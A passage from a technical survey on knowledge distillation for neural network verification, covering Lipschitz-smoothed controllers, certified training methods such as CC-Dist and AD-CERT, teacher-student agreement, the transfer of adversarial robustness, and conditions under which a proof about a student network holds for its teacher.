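The benefit is easiest to see in ReachNN, a verifier by the same five researchers. Over a box of states, ReachNN approximates the network N by a polynomial P and adds a bound on the approximation error. It divides side j of the box, which runs from lⱼ to uⱼ, into pⱼ parts and compares P with N at one sample point cₖ per cell. The error bound is

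ε = L √(Σⱼ ((uⱼ − lⱼ)/pⱼ)²) + maxₖ ‖P(cₖ) − N(cₖ)‖.

The second term is the largest difference at the sample points. The first accounts for the states between those points, where the difference can grow in proportion to L and the cell size.

Suppose the box has three sides of length 0.1, each divided into ten parts, which makes 1,000 samples. The first term is 4.2 with L = 244.3, which is useless for a steering command that ranges from −1 to 1. It falls to 0.23 with L = 13.1. ReachNN would need about 187 parts per side, or 6.5 million samples, to reach 0.23 with the larger constant. A large error also widens the set of states after the step, which makes the next box and its first term larger.

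These two constants come from the main experiment, in which a simulated car drives at constant speed through a corridor, steers round a square obstacle and must be in the target region at the 40th step. The car is modelled as a Dubins car, whose state is two coordinates and a heading. Fan and colleagues trained the teacher, which has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, on 1.3 million examples from an optimal controller. They then distilled two students with different targets for L and ran ReachNN on all three networks.

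| Controller | Lipschitz constant | ReachNN's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 244.3 | unknown, failed at step 15 | 13 hours |
| Student with target 100 | 100.0 | unknown, failed at step 34 | 13,765 s (3.8 hours) |
| Student with target 0 | 13.1 | proved | 4,657 s (78 minutes) |

In simulations from random starting states, all three controllers appeared to satisfy the property, so the teacher's "unknown" result is probably due to loose bounds rather than unsafe driving. The three networks are the same size, so the whole gain comes from the weights. The reduction per layer is moderate. Each network has three weight matrices, so a product of 244.3 corresponds to an average factor of about 6.3 per layer, and a product of 13.1 to about 2.4.

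### Limits of smoothing

A smaller constant helps some verifiers more than others. In a separate example, Fan and colleagues trained networks with different constants to imitate the same optimal controller for a system with two state variables. Sherlock, which handles ReLU networks and uses the fact that they are piecewise linear, proved the property in 6.0 seconds at each constant they tried (8.3, 50.0 and 93.6). ReachNN, tested on the same problem with networks that mix ReLU and tanh, took 1,063 seconds at a constant of 9.34 and failed after 6,668 seconds at 100. ReachNN's long running time therefore comes largely from its own error formula. An engineer whose network suits Sherlock might gain little from smoothing it, at least for constants below 100.

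A third tool, Verisig, handles tanh networks by turning each neuron into a differential equation. Smoothing helped it, but not enough to reach step 40 on the car. It failed at step 6 for a network with a constant of 348.6, at step 14 for 150.4 and at step 18 for 17.1. Each run took between 12 and 15 seconds.

Smoothing also changes how the car drives. The student with the smallest constant turns more slowly and passes closer to the obstacle than those with larger constants. The proof shows that it never touches the obstacle in the model, but a real car deviates from any model, and a smaller clearance leaves less room for such deviations. The error tolerance of 0.05 was also fairly generous. If it refers to the mean squared error in J_loss, the student's command may typically differ from the teacher's by about 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. The student's own proof doesn't depend on this difference,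 but a proof transferred to the teacher would.

In *Cocktail* (2021), Wang, Huang and colleagues lower the Lipschitz constant less directly. Their teacher mixes several controllers, using weights that another network adjusts from state to state, and would be hard to verify as a whole. They distil it into a single student. In a random share of updates, they perturb the state in the direction that most increases the student's error and train the student to still give the teacher's original command. They also penalise large weights in the student. Both measures tend to make the student smoother, and they report shorter verification times as a result. Other researchers have used Fan and colleagues' two-objective method to train students that approximate image-based controllers.

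### Training a classifier on its own bounds

For image classifiers, the usual way to make a network easier to verify is certified training, which includes a verifier's bounds in the training loss. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss

max ℓ(N(x′), y) over all x′ in X,

where X is the set of allowed perturbations of a training image x, y is its label and ℓ is the cross-entropy. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it from below or above.

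Adversarial training approximates it from below. It runs an attack such as PGD to find a bad perturbation and trains the network on the attacked image. The resulting networks resist most attacks, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) approximates the maximum from above, by applying interval arithmetic to every training image. If the inputs to a layer lie within a distance r of a centre μ, the outputs of its linear part lie within r′ of μ′, where

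μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, IBP subtracts the upper bound of each wrong class's score from the lower bound of the correct one. If every difference is positive, the image is certified. Training minimises the cross-entropy of these worst-case differences, so it favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

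Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, as the earlier two-neuron example showed, yet it works better in training than tighter methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the interval-based loss changing more smoothly with the weights, which makes it easier to minimise. After training, a verifier with tighter bounds checks the network.

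Training with IBP alone lowers accuracy, so newer methods combine both approximations. CC-IBP, for example, computes the score differences once on an attacked image and once with IBP, then takes a weighted average in which the IBP differences have weight α. For small perturbations, a very small α is enough. On CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.01 for a perturbation of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255.

### Adding a teacher to certified training

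The first method to distil certified robustness had a different purpose, which was to save training time. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, start from a teacher that is already certifiably robust and transfer this to students with newer architectures. They call the method Certified Robustness Transfer. Its guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most frequent class. If the top class has probability p₁ under this noise and the next has p₂, the answer cannot change within a distance

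R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.32. This is the ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixels together, not a limit on each pixel. The guarantee is also only probabilistic, because sampling can only estimate the probabilities.

Since R depends only on the outputs under noise, Vaishnavi and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's class probabilities on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 this was eight times as fast, on average, as SmoothMix, the method they used to train the teacher. The students were no less robust. At a radius of 0.25, a student with the RegNetX architecture had a certified accuracy of 69.57%, compared with 66.79% for the same architecture trained with SmoothMix and 68.25% for the teacher. The method changes only the training, so it did not reduce the computation needed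 for verification.

De Palma's teachers, by contrast, are almost impossible to certify. They are adversarially trained networks with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture as the students. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation of 2/255, the teacher classifies 88.23% of images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. The aim is for the student to learn accuracy from the teacher and become verifiable through certified training.

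De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to CC-IBP. It compares the networks' features, which are the activations just before the last linear layer, and not their final scores. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the clean image, hᵢ the student's on the attacked image, and [lᵢ, uᵢ] the interval that IBP computes for the student. The term is

R_dist = Σᵢ max{(aᵢ − tᵢ)², (bᵢ − tᵢ)²},

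where aᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ + αlᵢ and bᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ + αuᵢ. It shrinks the interval towards the attacked feature and penalises whichever end is further from the teacher. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's is 1.2 on the attacked image, and the IBP interval is [0.2, 3.2]. With α = 0.5 the shrunken interval is [0.7, 2.2] and the penalty is 1.44, mostly because the interval is wide. With α = 0.01 it is [1.19, 1.22] and the penalty is about 0.05, which mainly reflects the attacked feature.

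A few months later, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proposed a simpler loss, AD-CERT, which leaves the teacher out of the bounds altogether:

L = (1 − α) KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x_adv)) + α L_IBP.

The first term trains the student to give the same class probabilities on the attacked image x_adv as the teacher gives on the clean one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. The second term is the ordinary IBP loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that soft targets help because they set a finite gap between the student's scores. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and another class 0.05, the ideal gap is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing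 the scores apart.

The table compares both methods with CC-IBP, which has no teacher. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000, and both use images of 64 by 64 pixels. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs.

| Dataset and perturbation | CC-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist (De Palma) | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
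|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 | – |

CC-Dist improves standard accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points and certified accuracy by at most 1.2. AD-CERT certifies slightly more images but classifies fewer correctly. These differences are small, and De Palma acknowledges tuning the settings on the evaluation images, a common practice in this field that tends to inflate results. Melis and colleagues gave their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image, while De Palma allowed 600.

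When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist in their own software, AD-CERT's lead was much larger. With the same teacher and verifier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. But CC-Dist had reached 64.60% in De Palma's best-known run, so most of this gap probably comes from the teacher and settings, as Melis and colleagues partly concede. In the same rerun, the CC-Dist student classified 69.97% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, compared with 68.38% for the AD-CERT student. The CC-Dist student was therefore at least as robust in practice, and its certified accuracy was lower because its robustness was harder to prove.

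SortNet, a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, does better than both methods on CIFAR-10 at the larger perturbation, where it certifies 40.39% without a teacher. It does worse than both at the smaller perturbation, where it certifies 56.94%.

### Training for verifiability without a teacher

Certified training optimises bounds on the network's output. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead targets the unstable neurons that force a verifier to split a problem into cases. A neuron is consistent if it is active for both an image x and a perturbed image x′, or inactive for both. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy minus a multiple of the consistency, which is measured at the x′ where it is lowest.

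A neuron is either active or inactive, and this binary state gives no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore replace it with the cosine similarity between a layer's inputs to its ReLUs for x and for x′. Layers with few neurons get more weight, and another term keeps the final outputs similar. The method makes neurons consistent only at the perturbations used in training, and doesn't compute bounds during training as IBP does. The verifier later determines which neurons are stable over the whole perturbation set.

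An experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, compared four training methods on a network with 1.9 million parameters. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 120 seconds per image. With a perturbation of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it proved robustness for 46.3% of the images on the network trained with the researchers' own method. The three alternatives, two forms of adversarial training and an older penalty on unstable neurons, reached between 0.2% and 2.3%. The researchers' method produced a network with 68.7% stable neurons, compared with 17.2% or less for the alternatives. All four networks had a test accuracy of about 99%.

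The method worked even better when combined with others. Adding it to the older penalty raised the proved share from 1.5% to 88.5%, and adding it to standard adversarial training raised it from 0.2% to 83.4%, while test accuracy fell by half a point or less. On smaller networks, some combinations lowered accuracy by up to 5.7 points. At a perturbation of 0.3, the verifier proved nothing about the large network under any of the four methods, even though with the new method more than half of the network's neurons were stable and it resisted PGD on 91.9% of images.

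Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with certified training, which they consider slow. The MNIST results listed by Melis and colleagues suggest that certified training is much more effective at large perturbations. At a perturbation of 0.3, IBP alone certifies 93.80% of images and AD-CERT 93.98%, while Liu and colleagues' best result was 60.1% with their method alone and 79.4% when combined with the older penalty. The comparison is rough because the networks and time limits differ, but a teacher isn't necessary for high certified accuracy on this dataset.

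### What does the teacher add?

In certified training, the teacher mainly improves accuracy. The closest comparison is MTL-IBP, which uses the same loss as AD-CERT but with the true label in place of the teacher's probabilities. Over three runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues measured an average certified accuracy of 35.78% with the teacher and 35.05% without. The runs without a teacher varied by 0.90 points, more than the difference between the averages. On TinyImageNet the teacher seems to help more, with 40.06% standard accuracy compared with 35.97% without it. But De Palma changed MTL-IBP's settings and reached 41.20% standard accuracy and 26.37% certified accuracy, so part of the teacher's apparent gain probably comes from tuning. Neither version of MTL-IBP matched AD-CERT's 28.19% certified accuracy.

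An ordinarily trained teacher can lower the student's certified accuracy. When De Palma replaced the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP achieved without a teacher. Robustness also doesn't transfer from a robust teacher if the student is trained only on clean images. When Melis and colleagues trained a student this way, without the IBP term, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with 42.48% for the teacher. Matching the teacher on attacked images instead gave the student 41.64%. Another approach, input gradient alignment, matches the two networks' gradients with respect to the input.

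The teacher can also make verification slower. De Palma estimates that checking a CC-Dist student takes 55 to 75% longer than checking the same architecture trained with CC-IBP. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that is about 30 hours instead of 20. The bounds in the loss make these students verifiable, and imitating a network that verifiers cannot handle slightly offsets this.

The teacher has a clearer role for controllers, because it can label any state the engineer chooses. Without the teacher, Fan and colleagues would have needed the original training data or the optimal controller. They did not test whether a new network trained on that data with the same limit on L would have worked as well.

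There is little evidence that one student can be both much smaller than its teacher and trained for easier verification. Fan and colleagues, Melis and colleagues, and De Palma all use students with the teacher's architecture in their main experiments. De Palma made one preliminary attempt with a larger teacher, an 18-layer residual network, on TinyImageNet. This teacher was more accurate than the usual one (50.90% against 47.18%), but its student had lower standard accuracy (43.03% against 44.08%) and lower certified accuracy (26.09% against 27.40%). The larger teacher had trained for only 30 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the usual one, so longer training might give a different result.

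## How much of the teacher's behaviour does the student keep?

Most of the studies so far judge a student by its accuracy or by its average error relative to the teacher. Neither measure bounds the worst-case discrepancy, the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over the whole input set. Average agreement, such as the share of sampled images that both networks put in the same class, also differs from accuracy, which compares the student with the true labels.

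### Accuracy, agreement and the worst case

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may agree on every image or on only 80% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Classifiers with accuracies a and b agree on a share of inputs between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. High agreement can therefore result from high accuracy alone. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of three independently trained networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The third agrees with the second on at least 70% of inputs and with the first on at most 60%. To find out what a student learned from its own teacher, Stanton and colleagues compare it with a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher.

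The average and worst-case discrepancies can differ even more. Suppose two networks give identical outputs except on 1 input in 10,000, where they differ by 10. The mean squared error is 10²/10,000 = 0.01, which is the limit for the R4V students of DAVE-2, but the worst-case discrepancy is 10. A test on 1,000 random inputs would miss all such exceptions about 90% of the time.

More data narrows this gap only gradually. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines the student's error as the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a random input. If perfect distillation is possible in principle, a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough to bring this error below ε with probability 1 − δ. That number doesn't depend on how complex the models are, but it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The error is also an average over the distribution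 that the examples come from. Slightly perturbed photographs may have almost no probability under that distribution, so the error can be small even if the student often disagrees with the teacher on them.

### Why students fail to match their teachers

A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle copy it exactly. Stanton and colleagues tested this by training students only on the teacher's outputs. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the student copied the teacher almost exactly. The teacher had learned from only 200 handwritten digits and was about 85% accurate. When the student was trained on enough additional images labelled by the teacher, it gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

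The result was very different for ResNet-56, a residual network with 56 layers, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour images. Teacher and student agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even with synthetic images added to the training data. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it doesn't copy the teacher exactly. Adding more images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy.

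One possible cause is the data, since a student that matches the teacher on the training images may still answer differently on other images. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training images, using an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. The best reached 86% agreement on test images, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops at the same temperature of 4. Distilling on images the teacher had never seen also helped a little, raising agreement to about 85% at most.

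They found that optimisation was a more important cause. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation, and more varied images made this worse. With the heaviest image variations, agreement on the training images fell to 60% for a student with the teacher's architecture. Yet these variations gave better agreement on test images than several milder ones. Varied examples are needed to determine the teacher's function, but they also make it harder for the student to fit.

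Longer training did not solve the problem. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, because the teacher's own weights were one. Stanton and colleagues therefore started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor solution when the mixture contained up to 25% of the teacher's weights, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% at 37.5%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

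A smaller student cannot use this shortcut, because its weights don't correspond to the teacher's. But many networks that people verify are closer to the LeNet case. A controller with three inputs computes a simple function for the student to copy, and the engineer can use the teacher to generate as many labels as needed.

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports that when students deviate from the teacher, they tend to exaggerate its confidence levels. On images where the teacher's confidence was low, the student's was often even lower, even when both had the same architecture. These images are likely to be near a class boundary, where a small difference between the networks can change the answer.

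### How much of the agreement comes from the teacher?

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models to separate the teacher's influence from other effects of training. They compared distilled students with two controls. One was trained on the labels alone. The other was trained with the distillation loss, but with a uniform distribution over all classes in place of the teacher's output. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the distilled students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of their measures.

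Distillation brought a smaller ResNet-18 student closer to its ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet, but hardly at all on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, the distilled student disagreed with the teacher on 49.7% of test images, compared with 49.8% for the independent model, and the most accurate student was one trained with the uniform distribution. On ImageNet, distillation reduced disagreement from 26.4% to 23.5%, and the distilled student was the most accurate, at 70.3% compared with 68.4% for the best uniform control.

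The first result may have arisen because the TinyImageNet teacher's outputs on its training images were almost the same as the labels. It classified 99.98% of those images correctly, with very low loss. In a related experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues used ResNet-50 as both teacher and student and trained the teacher on heavily altered images, which lowered its training accuracy to 84%. The distilled student's disagreement with the teacher was then 13.6%, compared with 19.6% for the independent model. An engineer who wants a faithful student should therefore distil on inputs where the teacher's outputs differ from the labels.

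Where knowledge did transfer, students picked up the teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. In one experiment, a small language model learned from a teacher twice as wide to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Distillation raised its agreement with the teacher by up to 1.9 percentage points where the teacher was right and by up to 6.3 points where it was wrong. The gap probably arises partly because independently trained models already tend to agree with the teacher when it is right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

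The loss also favours copying mistakes. At temperature 1, with weight λ on the teacher's term, its derivative with respect to the student's score for a wrong class k is

qₖ − λpₖ,

where qₖ is the student's probability for that class and pₖ the teacher's. Training thus pushes qₖ towards λpₖ. If the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 0.6 and λ is 0.9, the target for the student is 0.54, and the student will probably make the same mistake. A teacher that the researchers had trained to write "tha" for "the" passed on this habit almost completely at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.1 it had no measurable effect.

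A student can copy some of its teacher's mistakes and still benefit from distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify the sprays of particles produced in colliders. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of networks and removed many more mistakes than it added. But where the student alone would have done better than the teacher, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes.

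Recent studies disagree about how closely agreement and accuracy are connected. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, found about the same agreement in four pairs of residual networks on CIFAR-10, although only some of the students gained accuracy. By contrast, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance gain from distillation, although agreement always fell short of 100%. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not by default count as proof that distillation succeeded.

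### Disagreement close to agreed inputs

All of these studies measure agreement on ordinary test inputs, while a robustness property concerns the perturbed inputs around them. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) looked for perturbations that make teacher and student disagree about an image on which they had agreed. They also measured the largest difference between the two networks' probabilities for any class across all allowed perturbations of an image.

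Their teachers were adversarially trained, and the students were 38% to 53% smaller. Besides standard distillation, they tested their own method, faithful distillation. At each training step, it searches for the perturbation that makes the two networks' outputs differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher on that perturbed input. Earlier adversarial methods perturb only the student's input and compare its output with the teacher's output on the clean image.

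The table shows some of the results. Agreement is the share of test images on which the networks agreed and an attack found no perturbation that made them disagree. For the probability gap, the first number is the largest difference an attack found and the second is a proven upper limit. Both are averaged over images.

| Dataset and perturbation | Agreement, standard | Agreement, faithful | Gap, standard | Gap, faithful |
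|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 90.2% | 95.6% | 0.11–0.73 | 0.06–0.25 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 68.7% | 91.1% | 0.26–1.00 | 0.12–0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 60% | 80% | 0.28–0.67 | 0.19–0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42% | 71% | 0.39–0.98 | 0.25–0.86 |

With standard distillation on CIFAR-10, the teacher and student agreed on fewer than half of the images under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. The true shares may be lower, because an attack can miss a disagreement. All the CIFAR-10 shares are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of only about 100 images, so they are not very precise.

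Faithful distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a proved limit near 1 is useless. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the proved limit for the faithful student is 0.86, while attacks found an average gap of 0.25. The true value is somewhere between the two. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, another adversarial method, RSLAD, had smaller gaps under attack, but faithful distillation had smaller proved limits for most perturbation sizes.

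### Does robustness survive distillation?

Since these teachers were robust, many of the disagreements probably arose because the student changed its answer and the teacher did not. Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary student inherits robustness. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) found that a student trained only on clean images can inherit much of it. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) found that standard distillation does not preserve it.

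The table compares their results. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under PGD. All the teachers were adversarially trained, some with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The student was ResNet-18 on ImageNet and MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, on the other datasets.

| Experiment | Teacher | Weight on true labels | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
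|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0 | 44.46% | 38.21% |
| Same | WideResNet | 0 | 45.75% | 5.46% |
| Same | WideResNet (TRADES) | 0 | 56.61% | 21.69% |
| Shao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet (TRADES) | 0.5 | 56.68% | 5.97% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0 | 28.36% | 1.30% |
| Same | WideResNet | 0.05 | 28.36% | 0.02% |
| Shao and colleagues, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 59.4% | 1.5% |

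The two papers contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. Goldblum and colleagues' favourable result comes from one teacher on one dataset. They also report that robustness hardly transfers from some teachers, or on CIFAR-100, and that it falls quickly once the loss includes the true labels. Shao and colleagues gave the labels and the teacher equal weight. The teachers in the third and fourth rows are almost identical, but the student trained without labels kept more than three times as much robust accuracy, though other settings, such as the temperature, may also have differed.

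The label term therefore has a drawback that doesn't show up in clean accuracy. In the fourth row, the student classified 92.56% of clean images correctly, above its teacher's 84.92%. The ImageNet student was also more accurate than its teacher on clean images, but it was no more robust than a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, which reached 2.0%.

The second row is odd because the student trained only on the teacher's outputs, yet was eight points more accurate than the teacher on clean images. Perhaps this teacher's predictions on its training images were so confident that they nearly matched the labels, as with the TinyImageNet teacher above. In that case, setting the label weight to zero would change little.

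Training on attacked images gives better results, as it did for Melis and colleagues. Goldblum and colleagues' method does this, and with the ResNet-18 teacher the student reached 50.22% accuracy under attack, higher than the teacher. All of these figures come from attacks, and certified accuracies could be far lower.

### Matching the slope as well as the output

Standard distillation compares the two networks' outputs at the training images but doesn't constrain how quickly those outputs change as the images are perturbed. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 in both networks at some image. If that lead shrinks by 5 per unit of perturbation in the teacher and by 50 in the student, then after a perturbation of 0.03 the correct class still leads by 0.85 in the teacher but trails by 0.5 in the student.

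Shao and colleagues address this with input gradient alignment, which adds a third term to the distillation loss:

‖∇ₓ ℓ_S(x) − ∇ₓ ℓ_T(x)‖.

Here ℓ_S and ℓ_T are the cross-entropy losses of the student and teacher on the image x with its true label, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The term needs no attacked images during training. On ImageNet it raised the student's robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5% but reduced its clean accuracy from 66.3% to 54.2%. On CIFAR-10 it raised robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81% with no loss of clean accuracy. Combining it with training on attacked images raised robust accuracy to 27.50%, still far below the teacher's 56.68%.

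They also state a theorem. Suppose the teacher's class does not change within a distance δ of any example in the dataset. Then the student is robust to at least the same distance, under two assumptions. The student must be perfect, meaning that its distillation loss is zero on every example, and both networks must be linear throughout the region around each example. Two linear functions with the same value and the same slope at x are equal, so

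N_S(x + e) = N_S(x) + g·e = N_T(x) + g·e = N_T(x + e)

for every perturbation e up to δ, where g is the common slope.

The assumption of zero loss can't be met exactly. The loss includes the cross-entropy with the true label, which is zero only if the student gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, and no finite scores can achieve that. If only the two terms that compare the networks are assumed to be zero, the proof has a gap when there are more than two classes. The alignment term compares the slope of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the slopes of the class scores, and different slopes can give the same sum. Suppose both networks give probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. If the student's second score rises faster than the teacher's, and its third rises more slowly by the same amount, the slope of the loss is the same for both networks, but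 the student's second class can still overtake its first within δ. Matching the slope of every class score separately would close this gap.

Linearity is a demanding condition too. If a ReLU network is linear throughout a region, usually all its neurons are stable there, so a verifier has no cases to split. Where the theorem applies, a verifier could therefore generally check either network directly.

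A second result, which needs neither assumption, bounds the difference between the two networks' losses on a perturbed image. The bound is the sum of three terms: their losses on the clean image, the difference between their gradients multiplied by δ, and a measure of how far each network is from linear. Shao and colleagues estimated these quantities on CIFAR-10, and students with smaller values were generally more robust. But at δ = 8/255, the student's nonlinearity alone added 4.9 to the bound with gradient alignment and at least 2.4 with any method. A cross-entropy below about 0.69 guarantees a correct classification, so bounds this large cannot show that the student's answer stays correct.

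### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Robustness does not pass reliably from teacher to student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that the most robust teacher did not produce the most robust student. They distilled publicly available robust networks into ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on attacked images, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. The teachers below are all WideResNets, with names that give the depth and then the width.

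| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Attacks that also fool the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The results are best matched by the last column, which gives the share of training images for which an attack designed against the student also works against the teacher. Where this share was low, the teacher gave very confident answers on the attacked images, and the student's robustness on test images declined late in training. The common explanation that a small student cannot follow a much larger teacher fits less well, because the 70-layer teacher did far better than the 28-layer one.

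Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that a given student architecture cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 models per architecture using six methods and collected the images that all 60 got wrong under attack. ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images out of 50,000, MobileNetV2 had 8,979, and the much larger WRN-34-10 had 1,559. If the teacher gives a confident answer on such an image, the student can match it only by memorising incidental details that an attacker can exploit.

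For a simplified two-layer student that cannot represent one of the relevant features, a confident teacher provably leads to a robust error of about one half or more, while an uncertain teacher allows the error to approach zero. In experiments with real networks, students' robust accuracy, averaged over five distillation methods, was 40.68% with a teacher that was confident on the difficult images and 50.59% with one that was uncertain. The choice of teacher matters especially for verification, because the smaller a student is, the more images it is likely to be unable to learn.

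### From the student back to the teacher

These studies measure what passes from teacher to student. Transferring a proof from the student to the teacher would require inferring the teacher's behaviour from the student's, and a robust student is no evidence of a robust teacher. In one of Shao and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the teacher was an ordinarily trained vision transformer and the student was a ResNet-18 trained with input gradient alignment. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation of 0.003, the student classified 25.0% of the images correctly, compared with 6.0% for the teacher. So on at least 19% of the images, the student withstood the attack and the teacher did not.

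Under the theorem's ideal conditions, the two networks would be equal around every example, so the worst-case discrepancy there would be zero and the inference would work in both directions. For a real student the discrepancy is above zero, and whether a proof carries over depends on how large it is compared with the student's margin.

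## When does a proof about the student also hold for the teacher?

A proof about the student covers the teacher if the student satisfies the property with room to spare and the two networks' outputs never differ by more than that room. To make this exact, let X be the input set, S the set of safe outputs, and ε an upper bound on the worst-case discrepancy:

‖N_T(x) − N_S(x)‖ ≤ ε for all x in X.

The student satisfies the property with margin ε if, for every x in X, S contains every point within distance ε of N_S(x). If it does, the teacher also satisfies the property, because for every x in X the teacher's output N_T(x) lies within ε of N_S(x) and is therefore in S.

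This argument requires that the margin and ε be measured in the same norm and that the bound hold on all of X. It doesn't depend on the student's size, training or average accuracy. In practice, an engineer shrinks the safe set by ε on every side and uses an ordinary verifier to check whether the student's outputs stay inside the smaller set.

Suppose a steering angle must stay between −10 and 10 degrees, and a verifier proves that the student's angle stays between −6 and 6, leaving a margin of 4 degrees. If ε is 3, the teacher's angle stays between −9 and 9, and the property holds. If ε is 5, the teacher's angle is only guaranteed to stay between −11 and 11, which doesn't prove the property. The teacher may still be safe, because ε may be an overestimate or the largest differences may occur where the student's angle is close to zero. In the second case, it helps to divide X into parts and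 compare the margin on each part with a separate ε for that part. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* allows a different ε for each region and each output.

For a classifier, the margin is the lead of the top class. Let s be the student's scores and t the teacher's, and suppose that no score differs by more than ε. If the student's class c leads every other class j by at least m, then

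t_c − t_j ≥ (s_c − ε) − (s_j + ε) ≥ m − 2ε.

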